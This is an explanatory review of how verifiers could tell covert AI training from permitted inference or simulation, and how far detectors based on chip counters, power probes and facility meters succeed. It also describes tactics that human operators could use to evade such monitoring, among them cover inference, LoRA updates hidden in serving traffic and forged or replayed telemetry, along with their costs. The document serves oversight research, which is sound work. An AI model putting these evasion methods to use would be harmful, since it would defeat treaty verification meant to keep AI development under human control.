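# The Computing Cost of Disguising AI Training as Inference or Scientific Work

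## Training, inference and scientific computing as an outside monitor sees them

Compute verification is the study of how an outside party could check what AI chips are doing without trusting whoever runs them. Much of it depends on distinguishing training from inference. Training creates or changes an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs an already trained model. Some proposed agreements would restrict training but let data centers continue inference and scientific simulation. The outside party, or verifier, would then have to tell training from the permitted work, and the operator of the chips may have a reason to disguise one as the other.

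An operator who wants to train covertly can disguise the run by altering it so that its power draw, memory use or network traffic looks more like permitted work. As a result, the operator usually loses computing time, needs more chips, or ends up with a model that learns less from each token (one of the word fragments that language models read and write). How large are these effects, and are they large enough to matter?

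Informed guesses about the cost of disguise have differed. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggested that the lost efficiency might make many kinds of obfuscation too expensive in a frontier run costing tens of millions of dollars. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered determined states and guessed that an operator could fake its chips' utilization for something like a 20% increase in cost, which a state could afford. Neither guess came from an experiment. Researchers began publishing measurements in 2026.

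### Why a rule might allow inference and restrict training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, where verifiers could use inspectors, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If those methods could not give enough assurance,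 the operator would have to switch the chips off, which gives honest operators a reason to make their work easy to verify.

The case for sparing inference is partly political, because countries that join can keep using existing AI services. It is also partly technical. Scher and colleagues argue that checking whether anyone is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. They acknowledge that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, the rules would have to cover inference too. The boundary between training and inference may also weaken. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models increasingly gain ability from computation at inference time, and that the two kinds of work may come to look more alike on the chip.

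The United States had a much looser rule in Executive Order 14110, which took effect in October 2023 and required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. The White House rescinded it in January 2025. The order relied on reporting, and Heim and colleagues noted that it lacked practical ways to catch a violation, such as randomized inspections. The treaty text is only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Neither document requires any operator to accept workload monitoring today.

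The thresholds help show when the slowdown from a disguise would matter. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. With 10,000 chips and no loss of efficiency, reaching 10^24 would take about 28 hours. A disguise that tripled the time would stretch the run to three and a half days, which would hardly deter anyone. At 10^26, the same tripling would turn four months into nearly a year. That delay would matter to an operator in a race, and it would give the verifier far more time to notice the training.

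### What happens in a training step

A training run repeats one cycle, called a step. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model layer by layer and compare its predictions with the real text, which gives a single measure of error called the loss. The backward pass works back through the layers to compute a gradient for every parameter, which is how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Chips that handled different parts of the batch then exchange their gradients and add them up, and the optimizer update uses the total to adjust the parameters.

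Most of the arithmetic in a layer is the multiplication of a parameter matrix W by the inputs x. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass needs two products of the same size. One combines the incoming error with x to give the gradient of W, and the other multiplies the error by the transpose of W to hand it down to the layer below. That adds about 4N. A training step therefore takes roughly 6N FLOP per token, three times the forward pass alone. (The optimizer update adds little, because it happens once per step and not once per token.)

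Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that no evader can escape this ratio. They say that training takes three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens, and that an operator can move that energy around but cannot remove it without giving up the weight updates. This seems right, but a verifier who reads only a power meter does not know how many tokens the chips have processed. Training on one billion tokens takes about as much arithmetic as reading three billion tokens of users' prompts. The ratio becomes evidence once the operator has described the chips' work in enough detail for the verifier to count the tokens.

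Timing is more useful to a verifier. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe large-scale training as an alternation between a high-power phase, when the chips do the forward and backward passes, and a low-power phase, when they exchange gradients. In their simulations, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and the power of the training load falls by about 30% in the low phase. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so power use rises and falls across the whole cluster at once. The simulations use a model that other researchers built to study the stability of electrical grids. There is some evidence from practice that synchronized swings are real and large. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, during which the data center's power consumption jumped by tens of megawatts at a time.

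The optimizer update also causes a brief drop in a chip's power draw. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. The update did more than any other part of a training step to make training recognizable. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute the drop to limited memory bandwidth, since the chip must read and rewrite many numbers while doing little arithmetic on each.

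Training also fills memory differently, because besides the parameters, a chip has to hold gradients, the optimizer's running averages, and the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses telemetry, which are readings of a chip's power, temperature, memory use and data transfer that do not reveal the data itself. Among other signals, it measures how much memory use grows in the first 30 seconds and how soon it levels off.

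### Prefill, decode and scientific codes

Inference on a language model has two phases, prefill and decode. Prefill is essentially a forward pass in which the chips process the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy and their power draw high. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the parameters from memory again, along with stored results for the text so far. Memory speed therefore limits how fast decode runs, and the chips draw less power than during prefill.

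Prefill is harder than decode for a verifier to distinguish from training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and computed the arithmetic intensity of each (operations per byte moved to or from memory). They found that 101 fell within the range of training. Prefill at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly, while decode stayed limited by memory. A single reading of how hard a chip is working therefore cannot separate prefill from training, so a detector has to follow the readings over time.

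Power draw should vary less regularly during inference than during training. Serving software adds and drops users' requests at every decode step, so Kimpson and colleagues model decode power as noise with no fixed rhythm, and prefill as short pulses at random times. They chose the sizes of these fluctuations themselves. The contrast with training is therefore inferred from how serving software schedules its work, and power measured on a busy inference cluster could be more or less regular than in their model.

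Network traffic between groups of chips may offer the sharpest contrast between training and inference. Separate copies of a model that are serving users exchange little data with each other, and their inputs and outputs are mostly tokens of a few bytes each. Copies that are training together must share gradients. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per gradient, that is 140 gigabytes per step before compression. Scher and Thiergart regard this gap as especially promising, and propose wiring chips into pods of perhaps 128 with only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. But they list it under "speculative differences" and warn that better distributed training methods could close the gap. Inside a pod the contrast mostly disappears, since both kinds of work benefit from fast links.

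Scientific computing is harder to characterize because it covers so many programs. A typical simulation of fluids or weather divides space among the chips, advances the state by a small time step, swaps boundary values between neighboring chips, and repeats. This cycle of computing and communicating can be as regular as the one in training. Some codes, such as large Fourier transforms, spend most of their time moving data. Others, such as simulations of many bodies attracting one another, do a lot of arithmetic on each byte. The clearest difference from AI work is probably numerical precision. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI work can use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues' treaty text would let the verifier restrict precision for this reason.

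A rule that permits simulation seems to make the verifier's job harder than one that permits only inference. Kimpson and colleagues say that their method detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, so other loads with a similar cycle will also trigger it.

### Two kinds of evader

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer from an operator who owns the hardware, because this difference affects what an evader can hide and how much computing it takes to hide it.

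A cloud customer controls only the software it runs on rented machines. The cloud provider already knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, because it sends the bills, and Heim and colleagues judge that this record is very hard or impossible for the customer to alter. Power use and traffic between machines are easier to manipulate, though probably with some loss of performance. The customer can also split a run among several accounts or providers so that no large job appears under any one of them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this tactic alongside adding noise to the way a job uses its chips.

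An operator who owns the building and the chips also controls nearly everything else, including the software that reports the telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could invent the readings or replay old ones from an authorized job. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold against this evader only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings. The verifier could instead use its own off-chip sensor, such as a power meter or current probe. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include such sensors among six possible layers of verification, but expect evaders to be able to get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research has advanced substantially. Even with a trusted meter, the owner could place batteries between the chips and the meter so that its readings no longer match the chips' power draw. Kimpson and colleagues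 do not analyze the case of an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely.

A customer who disguises training pays rent on every chip-hour the disguise wastes. An owner has already bought the chips, so the waste mostly delays the training and leaves less chip time for permitted work.

### Four ways to disguise a run

The 2026 experiments cover many tactics. Rahman and Tajdari alone tested 20 families of them. The tactics fall into four groups according to what the operator changes.

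| Disguise | What the operator changes | Trace it should weaken | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover work | Runs permitted computation beside or between training steps; idle time and slowed-down chips have a similar effect | The rhythm of the steps and the share of time that looks like training | Fewer training tokens per second |
| Altered batches | Varies how much data each step processes, so that steps differ in length | The regular beat in the power draw | Mainly learning: the model may need more tokens to get equally good |
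| Restricted operations | Avoids or limits operations that inference lacks, for example by updating only a small part of the model | The backward pass and the optimizer update | Less freedom in what the model can learn, and sometimes extra computation |
| Padded communication | Adds traffic between chips, or spreads it out in time | The exchange of gradients | Network capacity, time and possibly extra chips |

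A disguise can combine cover work with restricted operations. In one combination that was particularly hard to detect, the operator trains only a small add-on to the model, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and hides those brief updates in long stretches of ordinary inference.

Hiding one trace of a job can also make another easier to notice. Rahman and Tajdari ran 36 disguised jobs on a desktop computer and recorded the graphics chip's own power readings and the power drawn at the wall socket. The rest of the machine drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts with several of the disguises, because the main processor was doing the work of manipulating the graphics chip's readings.

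## Measuring the cost of disguise in comparable units

The 2026 papers on disguised training report its computing overhead in different units. Gargiulo and Kulp give the fraction of training speed that a disguise removes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* gives the extra time per training token and, for some disguises, the extra tokens. Rahman and Tajdari measured detection rates but not the evader's overhead. Readers who compare these figures directly can easily rank the disguises in the wrong order, because a 60% loss of speed makes training take 150% longer, which is more than a 100% increase in time.

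### Throughput penalty and extra time

Suppose an undisguised run processes r₀ training tokens per second and the disguised run processes r. Only tokens that the model learns from count, so cover inference adds nothing to r. The throughput penalty p and the extra time c are then

p = 1 − r/r₀

c = r₀/r − 1

Since r/r₀ equals 1 − p, the conversion is c = p/(1 − p), and in the other direction p = c/(1 + c).

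Gargiulo and Kulp's penalties ranged from 28.1% to 69.3%, which means about 39% to 226% more time. The two measures are close when the slowdown is small. Scher and Thiergart's guess of a 20% increase in cost, if all of it is chip time, corresponds to a penalty of 17%. The measures diverge as the slowdown grows, because a penalty cannot exceed 100% but extra time has no limit. Raising the penalty from 80% to 90% doubles the length of the run.

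Converting before averaging is also safer. The mean of 28.1% and 69.3% is 48.7%, which converts to 95% extra time. Converting each figure first and then averaging gives 132% extra time.

### Learning cost

Under some disguises, the chips still process training tokens at full speed, but the model learns less from each token. The learning cost is the percentage by which a disguise increases the number of training tokens needed to reach a given loss. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* measured it by training a small model on 400 million tokens under a disguise, then comparing that number with the tokens that undisguised training needed to reach the same final loss. One disguise had a learning cost of 93%, so undisguised training would have needed only about 207 million tokens.

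Learning cost and extra time multiply. If an honest run needs D tokens at t seconds each, the disguised run needs D(1 + learning cost) tokens at t(1 + c) seconds each. Its total compute, in the sense of how long it occupies the chips, is therefore

(1 + c) × (1 + learning cost)

times the undisguised amount. With 39% extra time and a learning cost of 50%, the total is 1.39 × 1.5, or about 2.1 times the original. Adding the two percentages would give 1.89. The formula is exact when both numbers describe the same disguised run. If they come from separate experiments, it assumes that the two disguises would not interfere with each other, which may be wrong.

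An operator can also stop training after the original number of tokens and accept a worse model, in which case the learning cost is measured in lost quality, not time.

The type of overhead matters for any rule that counts training operations, such as the 10^24 FLOP threshold in Scher and colleagues' treaty text. Idle time adds chip-hours but no operations, and cover inference adds operations that are not training, but extra training tokens count toward the threshold. If disguise required 93% more training tokens, a run that would otherwise have used 6 × 10^23 FLOP would use about 1.16 × 10^24 and exceed the threshold.

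### A unit that measures room, not cost

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses yet another unit. It expresses the amount of hidden computation that a power meter cannot rule out as a fraction of the machine's peak capacity in the declared number format. The fraction can exceed one because hidden work may use a less precise format that the chip runs faster. On an Nvidia A100, for example, the peak rate for 8-bit integers is twice the rate for 16-bit numbers. The paper counts the operations that the chip executes, which can be more than the training algorithm requires. Chips often recompute intermediate results to save memory, for instance, which adds operations without adding any training.

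This fraction describes how much capacity the operator can use, so it does not directly measure the time added by disguise. Calculating that time also requires knowing how fast the run would have gone in the open, since real training does not reach peak speed either. If the hidden run gets 0.4 of peak capacity and an open run would have managed 0.5, the hidden run takes only 25% longer.

### What the disguised run is compared with

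The penalty for a disguise is measured against an undisguised run, and the choice of that run can change the result by more than a factor of two. Gargiulo and Kulp compare all their disguises with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter of an existing model. For the disguise that hides LoRA updates among inference, the 69.3% penalty on the smallest model therefore combines the effects of the cover inference and the switch to LoRA, which may partly offset each other.

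In theory, LoRA requires less computation. It leaves the original parameter matrix unchanged, so a training step can skip the gradient calculation for that matrix, which is one of the step's three large matrix products, though it adds some much smaller products for the add-on, or adapter. That leaves about two thirds of the arithmetic. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training software, gives a similar figure of about 67% of the compute.

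In practice, whether LoRA is faster than full fine-tuning depends on the model and the chip. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed both methods on an A100 with three models of 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The forward and backward passes together took 11% to 47% longer with LoRA. Ko attributes the slowdown to the adapter's small operations, which the chip has to run one after another, and says that only a large model saves enough arithmetic to make up for the delay. Gargiulo and Kulp, who used models of 4 to 21 billion parameters on a newer H200, say that LoRA is generally much faster than full fine-tuning.

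A 69.3% penalty (p = 0.693) means 226% extra time compared with full fine-tuning. If honest LoRA runs s times as fast as full fine-tuning, the extra time compared with honest LoRA is s/(1 − p) − 1. With the theoretical s of 1.5, that is 389%. If LoRA instead took 25% longer than full fine-tuning, as it roughly did for Ko's largest model, the extra time would be 161%.

The right baseline depends on what the operator wanted to do. An operator who only wanted an adapter should compare with undisguised LoRA. If the disguise forces an operator to give up full fine-tuning, the operator should compare with full fine-tuning and also count any reduction in learning. That reduction can be close to zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the research article behind the Hugging Face guide, found that LoRA learned as much per example as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets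 of instructions and reasoning. LoRA also matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for correct answers, even with the smallest possible adapter. It learned less efficiently when datasets were too large for the adapter's capacity, and in some settings it also did worse with large batches. The near-zero estimate therefore should not be applied to pretraining, the initial training of a new model on a very large body of text.

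### Wasted, displaced and idle computation

Cover work takes chip time away from training, but that time is wasted only if the work has no other use, such as generating answers that nobody reads. Serving paying customers whom the operator would have served anyway wastes no computation, though it leaves fewer chips for training at any given moment.

This weakens Rahman and Tajdari's conclusion that the economics of dilution (mixing training with a lot of inference) and idle padding are "unviable at frontier scale". That is plausible for idle padding and fake inference. But the companies most able to train a frontier model also tend to serve many users, and the inference they already run for those users could disguise training.

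An operator may be able to train without displacing other work, because inference clusters spend part of their time idle. In *DeltaServe*, Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix. In a representative 20-minute stretch, average load was about 60% of the capacity provided for peak demand, and the pattern persisted over six months of records. Their system trains LoRA adapters on the spare capacity and backs off when requests arrive. On the same total hardware, it trained nearly 40% faster than a setup that reserved a separate chip for fine-tuning, and it met all its response-time targets.

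Smaller gaps exist even when a cluster is busy. Many large models divide some of their layers into "experts" on different chips and send each token to only a few of them, so chips whose experts receive fewer tokens finish early and wait. *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* (Balmau, Banka and colleagues, 2026) found that these waits took up 8–13% of prefill time even after the usual load balancing. The paper's system fills part of this waiting time with LoRA training. In 50 of 63 test workloads, it kept the delay of slower responses (the 90th percentile) within 10% of normal.

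Both teams mixed training with inference to save money, not to hide the training, and their results don't show whether a verifier would notice it. They do show that the mixing can waste almost no chip time. But if 40% of a cluster is idle and training could use all of it, matching the speed of a dedicated training cluster would still take 2.5 times as many chips. Both systems also depend on training an adapter for the model the chips are serving, so that the two jobs can share one copy of the parameters. An operator training a different model would need memory for a second set of parameters, as well as for the gradients and optimizer averages of full training. Idle inference capacity therefore looks much more useful for modifying an existing model than for creating a new one.

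### A five-to-one example

Suppose a training batch takes 3 units of computing and an inference batch with the same number of tokens takes 1, following the three-to-one ratio between training and a forward pass. The operator runs five inference batches for every training batch. Each cycle then takes 8 units, and training uses 3 of them, or 3/8 of the machine. The throughput penalty is 5/8, or 62.5%, and the extra time is 5/3, or 167%.

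If the inference is useless, the operator uses 167% more chip time than the training needed. If all of it is useful, no chip time is wasted, but training at the original speed takes 8/3 (2.67) times as many chips. A run that would have used 1,000 chips now spreads over 2,667, and the operator needs enough real customers to fill the equivalent of 1,667 of them. This assumes that training loses no efficiency when it spreads over more chips. On a fixed number of chips, the run takes 2.67 times as long whether or not anyone wants the inference, so the verifier gets the same additional time to notice it.

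In an intermediate case where 60% of the inference is useful, the waste is 40% of 167%, or 67% of the honest run's chip time.

Rahman and Tajdari diluted training with 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as much inference. If those multiples count batches of equal size, the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the costs they did not measure.

| Inference batches per training batch | Training's share of the machine | Throughput penalty | Extra time | Chips needed for the original speed |
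|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 67% | 1.67 times |
| 5 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 167% | 2.67 times |
| 10 | 23% | 77% | 333% | 4.33 times |
| 20 | 13% | 87% | 667% | 7.67 times |

With a LoRA adapter, the training batch would take about 2 units and the five-to-one cycle would take 7. The same schedule on the same chips would therefore take 250% more time than honest LoRA, but only 133% more than full fine-tuning.

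### Checklist for a reported cost

- Which unit is it? A throughput penalty has to be converted to extra time before it can be compared with other figures, and a learning cost has to be multiplied in. If the disguise uses cover work, ask how much of that work the operator wanted anyway.
- What is the baseline? For a disguise that trains only an adapter, look for the speed of undisguised adapter training on the same chip.
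- How large was the model? The learning costs in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* come from a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny. Size may matter for speed too: one of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises had half the penalty on a 21-billion-parameter model that it had on a 4-billion-parameter one, although the larger model also had a different architecture.
- What hardware did the experimenters use? Gargiulo and Kulp measured throughput on a single H200, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* on a single A100. One chip has no other chips to wait for. On a cluster, a disguise that delays one chip could hold up all of them, or cover work could fill time that the chips would otherwise have spent waiting.
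- Did anyone retune the disguised run? Settings that suit honest training may suit a disguised run badly and make the disguise look too expensive. After *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tuned the honest and disguised runs separately, the 93% learning cost fell to 81%. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate (the size of each parameter update) was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, so a comparison at a single shared rate would have been unfair to one of them.

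## What hardware monitors detect when the operator does not hide

An operator has a reason to disguise training only if a monitor would otherwise detect it. In 2026, three teams built detectors and reported how well they recognize undisguised training. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that the chip itself reports. Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe on one chip's power cables. Kimpson and colleagues, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole facility.

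Each detector judges every window, a stretch of readings lasting from five seconds to five minutes, separately. The detection rate is the share of training windows that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted windows that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all windows that it labels correctly, so this figure depends partly on how much of the test data was training.

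### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips continuously take measurements that an administrator can read through a standard software library. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these measurements once a second, covering power draw, temperature, clock speeds, how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, and how much data passes between the chip and the rest of the computer. They collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop graphics card to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 trained a model, 352 did inference, and 185 did other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

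The detector is a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined by vote. Software first reduces each 30-second window to 166 numbers, such as the average and spread of each counter and how closely the power draw resembles its value a few seconds earlier. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for use, one forest classifies the work as AI or not, and another classifies the AI work as training or not. The training forest uses only how power, memory use and clock speed vary over time. With absolute levels, it might learn how much power a particular model draws on a particular chip instead.

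The main result is 98.2% accuracy with a 3.06% false-alarm rate, both measured per window rather than per run. If the errors were spread evenly, a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The errors more likely cluster on certain kinds of permitted work, so some honest operators would cause almost no false alarms while others would cause them regularly.

The headline test also covers more than undisguised work. Rahman and Tajdari present it as a baseline without adversaries, but 421 of their 1,404 runs were disguised training and the test used 1,396 runs, so at least 413 disguised runs must have been in it. (Gargiulo and Kulp make a different mistake and quote the 98.2% as the detector's average against unfamiliar disguises. That average was 92.2%.)

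For undisguised work alone, the accuracy depends on how new the test material was:

- On new runs on familiar kinds of chip, it was 100%.
- On a kind of chip that the detector had never trained on, it was 100% for eight of the nine kinds and above 99% for the B200.
- On a workload that the detector had never trained on, it averaged 97.6%.

The 97.6% figure is probably the best guide to performance in real use, because a verifier will constantly encounter unfamiliar programs. The detector also needs varied training data. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on a single consumer graphics card, its accuracy on data center chips often fell below 50%.

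Two features of the test data make the detector look more accurate than it would be in practice. Training made up 62% of the runs, far more than it would in a data center permitted to run only inference. If only 1% of windows were training and the error rates stayed the same, about three quarters of the detector's flags would be false. The permitted work in the test data also left out inference servers that handle many users at once, which are mostly what a verifier would find. The tests were also limited to runs on eight or fewer chips.

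### A probe on one chip's power cables

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe is a coil that responds to changes in the current and misses any slower than 34 cycles a second, so it cannot measure how much energy the chip uses. Their detector uses 30 numbers, none of which depends on the signal's absolute strength. Most describe how the signal divides among fast and slow fluctuations. The rest describe how the current rises and falls, for example by giving the fraction of the window in which it is low.

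The 930 recordings each lasted five seconds. Of these, 680 came from 17 openly available language models, each recorded ten times on each of four jobs: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training with gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several batches before each optimizer update. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI programs, counting an idle chip as one.

The detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not been trained on. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%. Nearly all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, so an instrument that samples much more slowly, and is presumably cheaper, might be enough.

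The inference recordings contain only prefill, at the same batch size as the training. This makes the test hard in one way, because prefill resembles training more than decode does. But a real server switches between prefill and decode for many users, and nobody can tell from these recordings how often that mixture would cause a false alarm.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, which is the easiest part of training to recognize. For three models, this required using fewer batches per update. A large run that updated its parameters every ten seconds would leave about half of all five-second windows without an update. A verifier would need longer windows for such a run, and its accuracy with longer windows is unknown. Its accuracy on other chips is also unknown, because all the recordings came from one H200.

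### A power meter on the whole facility

The facility meter measures only the total power drawn by everything behind it. Kimpson and colleagues search its readings for the rhythm of synchronized training, which repeats about once a second. A spectrum, the standard tool for finding a rhythm, shows how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency. A steady rhythm appears as a sharp peak.

The speed of real training varies, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for anything from under a minute to several hours. These changes spread the training rhythm across many frequencies in a spectrum of the whole window, so the peak disappears. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use the Viterbi algorithm, a method also applied in sonar and gravitational-wave searches, to follow the peak as it moves.

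1. Take five minutes of power readings and subtract their average. Cut them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before.
2. Compute a spectrum for each frame, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 of a cycle per second apart, which gives 23 frequency bins.
3. Divide the strength of each bin by the median strength in its frame and take the natural logarithm. The result, L, is 0 for a typical bin and 1 for a bin that is 2.7 times as strong. Comparing bins within a frame stops a change in the facility's overall load from looking like a rhythm.
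4. Choose one bin in every frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score. The path gains the L of each bin it passes through and loses one point for every bin that it moves up or down between frames.
5. Divide the score by the number of frames, and flag the window if the result exceeds a threshold.

If k₁, k₂, … are the bins on the path and N is the number of frames, the score is

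V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where the maximum is over all possible paths. There are about 10^49 of them, but the computer does not have to try each one. For every bin in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, then works out the best way to extend those 23 paths to the next frame. That takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons for the whole window.

The one-point penalty separates a drifting rhythm from noise. Training leaves a strong bin in every frame, close to where it was in the frame before, so a path can follow it with little penalty. Inference also produces strong bins, but they are scattered, so a path must either incur penalties for long jumps or pass through weak bins. In one example from Kimpson and colleagues, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. They set the threshold so that 1% of simulated windows without a main training run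 would exceed it.

At that setting, the tracker detected every training window when the standard deviation of the rhythm's drift was at most 0.4 cycles per second. It detected 99% at 0.8 and 96% at 1.5, a large drift for a rhythm that starts between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% at a drift of 0.4. Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark detector that used the average spectra of training and permitted work, which no real verifier would know exactly. It detected every run, so a better detector could improve on the tracker by at most four percentage points.

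The 1% false-alarm rate comes from 2 of 200 simulated windows exceeding the threshold. With so few windows, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. Even at exactly 1%, an honest facility would set off about three false alarms a day, so a verifier could not act on one alarm alone.

#### What the meter has to do

The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the size of a rhythm with frequency f by

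|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing in a signal that repeats once a second. Averaging over a full second removes the swing entirely, because each reading covers one complete cycle and the highs cancel the lows. In the simulations, one-second averaging cut the detection rate to 32%, and taking only one reading a second cut it to 33%.

Two readings a second are enough only if the meter lets fast fluctuations through. A rhythm above one cycle a second then appears at a false, lower frequency, where the tracker can still find it. Many digital instruments filter out such fluctuations before sampling, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second. Detection would fall to between 45% and 63% if the equipment between the chips and the meter happened to suppress at least 90% of the swings at 1.0 to 1.2 cycles a second.

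These requirements are modest for a power meter, but a verifier should still check them, because a meter that reports only once a second, which is adequate for billing, is nearly useless for this kind of monitoring.

#### How far to trust the simulation

All the detection rates for the facility meter come from simulated power data. The grid researchers who built the model of training's power use took its settings from published measurements, but they could compare its output with real facilities only qualitatively because companies keep detailed power records private. Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their model of inference's power use against measurements, though they tried to make detection hard by giving inference larger fluctuations than training in the relevant frequency range.

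The one real measurement by Kimpson and colleagues is inconclusive. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts. This was expected, because a single chip does not pause to exchange gradients with other chips. The obvious next experiment is to put an external meter on a real cluster, which Kimpson and colleagues say they plan to do.

The simulated facility also has one main training run that takes up 90% of the AI load, though the tracker still caught runs that took up only a fifth. The rest of the load includes four small training runs of 1.25% each and some fine-tuning. The permitted case includes the small runs too, so the threshold is set to allow them. In a facility with 10,000 H100s, 1.25% is 125 chips. By the arithmetic in Scher and colleagues' treaty proposal, 125 chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about three months.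 A facility meter calibrated this way is suited to finding a frontier run that takes up most of a data center, but it could miss a much smaller run that the treaty would still ban.

### Comparing the three detectors

| | Counters on the chip | Probe on one chip | Meter on the facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Readings | Nine counters, once a second | Current, ten million times a second | Total power, 20 times a second |
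| Who controls the instrument | The operator, unless the chip protects the readings | The verifier | The verifier |
| Window | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Evidence | 1,404 runs on up to eight chips | 930 recordings of one chip | Simulation |
| Result for undisguised work | 97.6% accuracy on unfamiliar workloads | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | 96–100% of training detected |
| False alarms | 3.06% of windows, in a test that included disguised training | Part of the 3% of errors | Set at 1% of windows |

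These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the detectors, because each team chose its own permitted work and its own definition of success. For example, a facility meter was tested on distinguishing training from simulated inference, whereas a probe was tested on distinguishing training from both inference and 25 other programs.

The instruments also detect different signals. Counters that update once a second are too slow to follow a rhythm of one step a second, which is the only signal the facility tracker uses. The probe misses everything slower than 34 cycles a second. A verifier therefore benefits from using more than one instrument, because a change that hides training from one will not necessarily hide it from the others.

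### Forged readings

The on-chip counters seem to be accurate when nobody interferes with them. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket during 13 undisguised workloads, and it rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt that the graphics chip reported.

However, an operator who can forge or replay the readings does not need to disguise the training, so it runs at full speed with no loss of learning. The operator would therefore accept the slowdown or loss of learning that researchers measure against an on-chip detector only if forgery were harder. Forgery usually is harder for a cloud customer because the cloud provider reads the counters, so the results apply there as long as the verifier trusts the provider.

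Rahman and Tajdari say their results need three protections if the operator owns the hardware. The chip must protect the path from its sensors to the monitoring software, sign the readings so that no one can replay old ones, and prove that the monitoring software is genuine.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how a chip could sign its readings. The chip creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one inside, and shares the public one before monitoring begins. It signs its readings with the private key, and the verifier uses the public key to check that they came from that chip and that nobody altered them on the way. A signature does not show that the sensor measured correctly, though, and O'Gara and colleagues list tampering with the meters as one possible attack.

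Some chips already have features of this kind, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation AI chips are secure enough. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

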